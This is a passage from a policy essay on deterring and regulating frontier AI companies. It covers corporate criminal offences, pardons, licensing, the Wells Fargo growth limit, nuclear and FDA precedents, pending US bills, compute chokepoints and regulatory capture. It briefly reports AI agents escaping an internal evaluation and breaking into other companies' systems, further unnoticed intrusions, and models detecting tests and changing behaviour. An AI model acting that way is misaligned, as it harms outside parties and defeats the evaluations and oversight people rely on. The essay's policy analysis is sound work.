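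Governments can also stop asking a leader for advice. The US government's AI Safety and Security Board, set up in 2024, included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Officials could reserve such seats for leaders whose companies had complied with safety rules. Excluding a leader would not require a trial, since nobody has a right to advise a government, but officials would lose information from the companies they most need to understand. The excluded leader may find other governments to advise, as Zhao has done in Asia.

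Exclusion may also turn a leader against the government. When the White House held an event on electric cars in 2021 without inviting Tesla, Musk complained publicly and often. He later became one of Trump's biggest donors, though he had many other reasons for that.

Some leaders gain admirers from a fight with regulators. Benny-Morrison and Kadabashy reported that when Zhao appeared in Dubai after leaving prison, fans queued for photographs and one shouted that he was a martyr. A founder who mainly wants the respect of engineers and investors may lose nothing if officials denounce him. He might mind more if a panel of respected AI researchers concluded that he had been careless, and he would find it harder to dismiss their criticism as political persecution.

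### A new offence for AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but an AI system cannot commit a crime, and Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely covers OpenAI either. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than suing.

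Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. They would not need to show what any person, or the AI system, had been thinking. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes instead treating an AI system's acts as the company's own, as if the system were an employee. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been.

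The founder of the example company would struggle to prove reasonable precautions after skipping a required test. But Slabe's offence applies to companies, so the founder would bear only 2% of any fine. The offence also applies only after serious harm. A prosecution could still affect him through a public trial of the company's safeguards or an order to withdraw a model. To penalise him directly, legislators would have to add an offence for officers. Slabe worked on a precedent in Australia, where officers can face up to 25 years in prison if their negligence causes a death at work.

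If leaders can be prosecuted personally, a company may arrange for somebody else to take the blame. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed drug company executives for a book published in 1984, heard of companies with a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Naming the responsible person in advance, as Britain does for banks, makes this harder, provided that the person named is the one who really decides, which at the example company is the founder, whatever his title.

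A more serious objection is that personal penalties could encourage leaders to conceal AI accidents, which the public often learns about from the companies. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Leaders who feared prison might not order such a review, and might tell staff to stop writing things down. Legislators could promise lighter treatment to leaders who report promptly, and reserve the heaviest penalties for hiding an incident. Prosecutors did something similar when they gave Binance only partial credit for cooperating, because it had been slow to hand over recordings of executives' meetings.

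Prosecutors and presidents can also misuse criminal law. Weiss (2025), in *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*, reported that the White House described Zhao as a victim of the previous administration's "war on cryptocurrency". Senator Elizabeth Warren called the pardon corruption. Binance had done business with a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons founded. Auston-Babcock and Shannon (2026), in *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes*, counted 88 individual pardons in the first year of Trump's second term, excluding those connected with the Capitol riot and the 2020 election, and found that more than half were for white-collar offences.

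If the example company's founder thinks he has a 40% chance of a pardon after losing his case, his chance of suffering the penalty falls from 50% to 30%. To deter him, the penalty must then be as bad for him as losing more than $700 million, instead of $420 million. A president cannot pardon someone for a state crime, so a leader with political allies in Washington would find it harder to escape punishment for a state offence. But a state offence would also let 50 attorneys general prosecute a famous billionaire, and many of them plan to run for governor and could benefit from the publicity. An offence that depends on a plain fact, such as a missing test result, would be harder for them to abuse than one that requires a jury to decide whether a leader was reckless.

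## Licences, growth limits and orders to stop

A licensing law forbids the founder of the example company to release a model until an official has seen its test results and given permission, whereas prosecutors can punish him only after he has released an untested model. The official does not need to know whether the founder values being first at $0.2 billion or $20 billion, because no payment would make an unlicensed release lawful.

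Officials need to know what a company is doing and be able to stop it. Suppose they can block an untested model only if they discover it before release, and they discover half. The founder loses nothing by trying, so half of the untested models reach the public. A licence works better for public releases, because anyone can see that a model is on sale and check whether it is licensed. It helps much less with a model that the company uses only in its own laboratories.

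### The limit on Wells Fargo

The best-documented case of regulators withholding permission from a very large company is that of Wells Fargo, one of the four biggest American banks. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to federal and Los Angeles authorities because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts that customers had not asked for. The penalties equalled about three days of the bank's profit, which had been about $23 billion the year before.

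The scandal affected Wells Fargo more than the financial penalties did. John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned within five weeks, and the bank dropped its sales targets. But other abuses came to light in 2017, including charges for car insurance that borrowers did not need.

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still lend, but each new dollar of assets had to replace an old one. The limit would stay until the bank had improved its governance and risk management and an independent reviewer had checked the work. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year. Its shares fell 9% on the next trading day, when the whole market fell about 4%.

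In 2018 executives expected the limit to be lifted the following year, but the Federal Reserve kept it until 3 June 2025. By then the bank had changed its chief executive again, hiring an outsider, Charles Scharf. It had about 10,000 more people working on risk and control than in 2018 and was spending roughly $2.5 billion more a year on that work.

Bloomberg put the lost profit at $4 billion by August 2020. A rough estimate for the whole period can be made by comparing Wells Fargo with Bank of America, whose assets grew by 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. At that pace, Wells Fargo would have added about $840 billion in assets. Assuming those assets would have earned 1% a year and the gap opened steadily, the bank lost about $30 billion, or 160 times the 2016 penalties. The true figure may be a good deal lower, because much of the growth at other banks came from pandemic deposits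 that earned little.

Unlike a single payment, the limit gave the bank's leaders a reason to keep spending on controls for seven years, because it cost more the longer they took and they could not pay to end it. It is harder to say how much of the improvement it caused, since the sales targets had already gone, the new chief executive might have rebuilt the controls anyway, and other regulators had their own orders in force. Some misconduct also continued under the limit, and in December 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and accounts, partly for that conduct.

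Wells Fargo also had no controlling shareholder, so its board could replace two chief executives in three years. The founder of the example company would stay, but a growth limit would take away something he wants. Suppose the authorities freeze the company's training runs if they catch him skipping the test, and the freeze lasts long enough for him to lose the lead on the next three models. If he values the lead on each of them as much as the lead on this one, he loses the equivalent of $600 million. At a 50% chance of being caught, his expected loss is $300 million, more than the $210 million he gains by skipping the test.

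The result holds even if the official has badly misjudged how much the founder values being first. If being first is worth five times as much to him as the official estimated, losing it three times is also five times as bad. The freeze deters him whenever being first is worth more than $20 million to him, and combined with the maximum European fine it deters him at any value. The freeze fails if he thinks this model is decisive and later ones will not matter.

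Applying a similar limit to AI companies would be difficult for two reasons. The Federal Reserve could impose its limit because it already supervised banks, and AI companies have no such supervisor. Accountants can also measure a bank's assets every quarter, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities as precisely. A regulator could count computing power instead, though companies keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

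In April 2020 the Federal Reserve sensibly let Wells Fargo exceed its growth limit to make emergency loans to small businesses, provided that the bank gave the profits to the Treasury or charity. An AI regulator could similarly exempt computing power used for safety tests, if the company could not use the results to build a stronger model.

### What nuclear licensing costs

An American company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a reactor. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design. The NRC finished its technical review in about three and a half years and issued the final certificate in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied. Ten months later, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their planned plant because the expected price of its electricity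 had risen.

People blame licensing for delays that have other causes. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build two reactors and received their licence in 2012. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Most of the delay came after the owners had the licence, because of unfinished designs, faulty work and the main contractor's bankruptcy.

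The NRC can also shut down a running plant. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened. The plant stayed closed for about two years, and the heads of the company that ran it left after a body run by other nuclear operators condemned their management. A regulator would have struggled to get that result with fines alone.

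A six-year review would be far too slow for an AI model that will be replaced within months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, has a quicker method. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a procedure in which the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, so that the manufacturer can update the software without a new review. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, and it can order recalls or withdraw its permission.

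Most of those devices do one narrow job, such as reading X-rays, and reviewers can check how well they do it. The FDA had authorised no generative AI device at the time of the assessments Rost relies on. Recent general-purpose models can also detect tests and change their behaviour, so good test results may not show how a model will act once it is in use, and a licence based on those results would be no more reliable than they are.

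### What the states and Europe can do now

According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires official approval before a model is released or lets an agency block one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and requires large developers to register with the state. An earlier version of the act would have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk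 of critical harm, but the legislature removed that rule when it amended the act. Illinois has stricter checks than either state, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

A state attorney general who sued the example company for skipping a promised test might also ask a court for an order under general consumer protection law, but by then the public would already have the model.

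California may go further. In November 2026 it published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state and for emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The legislature has not enacted the recommendations.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, examine the model, including its source code, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. These powers have applied since August 2026, but the Commission does not license models before they go on sale. A company that ignores a request to withdraw a model faces a fine, which is too small to deter the founder of the example company. Cloud providers and business customers would probably stop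 offering a model that the Commission wanted withdrawn, which would trouble him more than the fine.

### The federal proposals

The US government relies mostly on promises. An executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call (2026) reported in June. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a self-regulatory framework. The six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

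Three bills before Congress would turn some of this into law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They say none would override stronger state laws. An earlier House draft included a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how companies develop models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

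Besides asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Dario Amodei called in his November essay for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. A month earlier, Politico had obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which is narrower than the essay's proposals.

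| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Reports by independent evaluators; no binding federal standards | Can block a dangerous model, but releases do not need approval |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Reports by independent evaluators | Must approve each advanced model before release |
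| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | Tests by government staff inside the company, against government standards | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Reports by registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Amodei's essay | Government | Company assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators | Wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

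Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers in its definition of catastrophic risk (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

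A narrow trigger protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it also helps a founder who skips a test. If nobody has run the test, the government may lack the evidence of imminent risk that it needs to act. The draft partly addresses this by having evaluators examine each company periodically, but the founder could release a model between their visits. The MONITOR Act would require him to show that the model had passed an evaluation before he released it, so he could not legally release an untested model.

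The SAFE AI Act would catch him earliest, because government testers already working in his company would see the model before his own staff started using it. It is also the only one of the three bills with anything like the Wells Fargo limit. The regulator could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on computing power and other inputs. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

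But an 18-month delay before the main rules take effect is very long in this industry, and the bill has only one Republican sponsor. Until then, the government would depend on emergency orders, which it could issue only for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

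Bureau of AI points out that a power to order a stop is easy to write into law, but that it is harder to settle what evidence triggers it and who may act, and to establish whether anyone has tried the shutdown procedure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. It similarly regards a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". A legislature could require every large developer to rehearse a shutdown once a year with an inspector watching.

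### Chips, data centres and contracts

A regulator who cannot easily stop the founder may be able to stop other companies from supplying him. The founder needs advanced chips, data centres with enough electricity, and often another company's cloud. Few companies supply each of these. He has no votes in them, and most have large businesses that a court order could hurt. The law could forbid them to serve a developer that has no licence.

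Cutting off a cloud contract would stop a training run the same day. Refusing to let the company buy new chips would work slowly, because it would keep those it had. If its rivals doubled their computing power every year and it could buy no more, after one year it would have half as much as they did, and after two years a quarter. Falling behind would be a severe penalty for a leader who wants to be first, but it would not prevent him from releasing the model he has already trained.

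Suppliers will not do this willingly, since they earn more when AI companies grow. They may also lose track of their products. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress he had not known that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China through a firm called Megaspeed. American law already restricted those exports, so a domestic licensing scheme that relied on chip sales would need its own records of where the chips were and who was using them.

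Governments are also customers, and can refuse to buy from a company that skips tests. In the one prominent attempt to use this power, however, the government wanted a company to remove safeguards. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its models' safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. After talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, The Hill reported. Anthropic kept its position and sold shares to the public that November. Losing government customers evidently did not ruin Anthropic, which had many others, but a smaller developer might have given in.

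### Can officials be trusted with the power?

The government's dispute with Anthropic is the best reason to worry about licensing. An official who can block a dangerous model can also threaten to block a safe one until its maker does what the government wants, and some officials may want control of AI as much as any founder does. If the government had also controlled Anthropic's licence when it wanted fewer safeguards in the company's models, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse.

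The law can reduce this danger by dividing the power. One body could run the tests and a second could decide on licences, with neither allowed to buy AI for the government. The United States did something like this in 1975 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. Putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, would combine promotion and regulation again.

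Courts and time limits also help. A legislature could let officials halt a release for 14 days on a plain fact, such as a missing test result, and require them to persuade a judge of a specific danger before extending the order. A mistaken or malicious order would then delay the founder by two weeks, and officials would have time to run the missing test. Judges sometimes rule against the government in such disputes, as when a federal judge temporarily blocked the order against Anthropic in March 2026. But courts tend to defer to officials who cite national security, and a judge may know no more about AI than the officials do.

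Large companies may capture a licensing system even if officials are honest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. OpenAI may have been sincere, but if licensing cost every applicant $500 million, as nuclear licensing cost NuScale, the expense would be 1% of the example company's annual revenue and would keep most start-ups out of the market. Legislators can exempt small developers, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties, but a small company that trained a dangerous model would still need a licence.

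Capture can also work through the evaluators. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set safety standards, and to make audits mandatory and independent. An experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues gives strong evidence that who pays an auditor matters. It covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and their plants cut pollution. A biased evaluator has even more room to mislead when auditing an AI model,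 because the model's risks are harder to measure than smoke. Anthropic's draft bill requires only that payment not depend on the results, which would not stop a company from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

Agencies may also be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that an approval requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. But there are only about five frontier developers, and it says this could make government testing faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Suppose each of the five releases a model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and one team of testers can review 12 a year. Three teams could review them all, but with only one, the backlog would grow by 18 models a year, and officials would soon come under pressure to approve models without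 reviewing them.

The effect of a licensing law depends partly on what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under American law before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected within a fixed period, usually 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market only by finding the application incomplete, which restarted the period. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. In 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions, and typical review times fell by about half over the following decade. An AI law could likewise forbid release without approval and set fees high enough to pay for prompt decisions.

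A founder may threaten to move his company abroad, but he would gain little if the law applied to every model sold in the country, wherever its maker was based, as Europe's already does. He would also need to move his researchers and find chips, which the United States can refuse to export. Moving would help him more if he wanted to use a dangerous model privately. An American licence requirement also would not slow down foreign rivals who don't need a licence. Amodei has written that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. But rival countries have checked on each other before. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the 1987 agreement under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

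The hardest problem is development that officials never hear about. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026 during internal evaluations, which a licence for public releases would not have covered. Engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic's staff also missed the intrusions that its later review uncovered. An official reading quarterly reports would have little chance of noticing what the companies' own staff missed.

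Resident inspectors would see more, and the NRC normally keeps at least two at every nuclear plant. But they can still fail, as bank examiners did at Wells Fargo. The examiners worked inside the bank for years before the scandal, and their agency later admitted that they had known in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about sales practices and had not pursued them properly. Inspectors at an AI company would need the right to see training plans and computing records, and protected contact with employees. They would also need to move regularly between companies so that they did not grow too close to one. Above all, someone must be required to answer their warnings in writing, because nobody made the Wells Fargo examiners act on what they knew.
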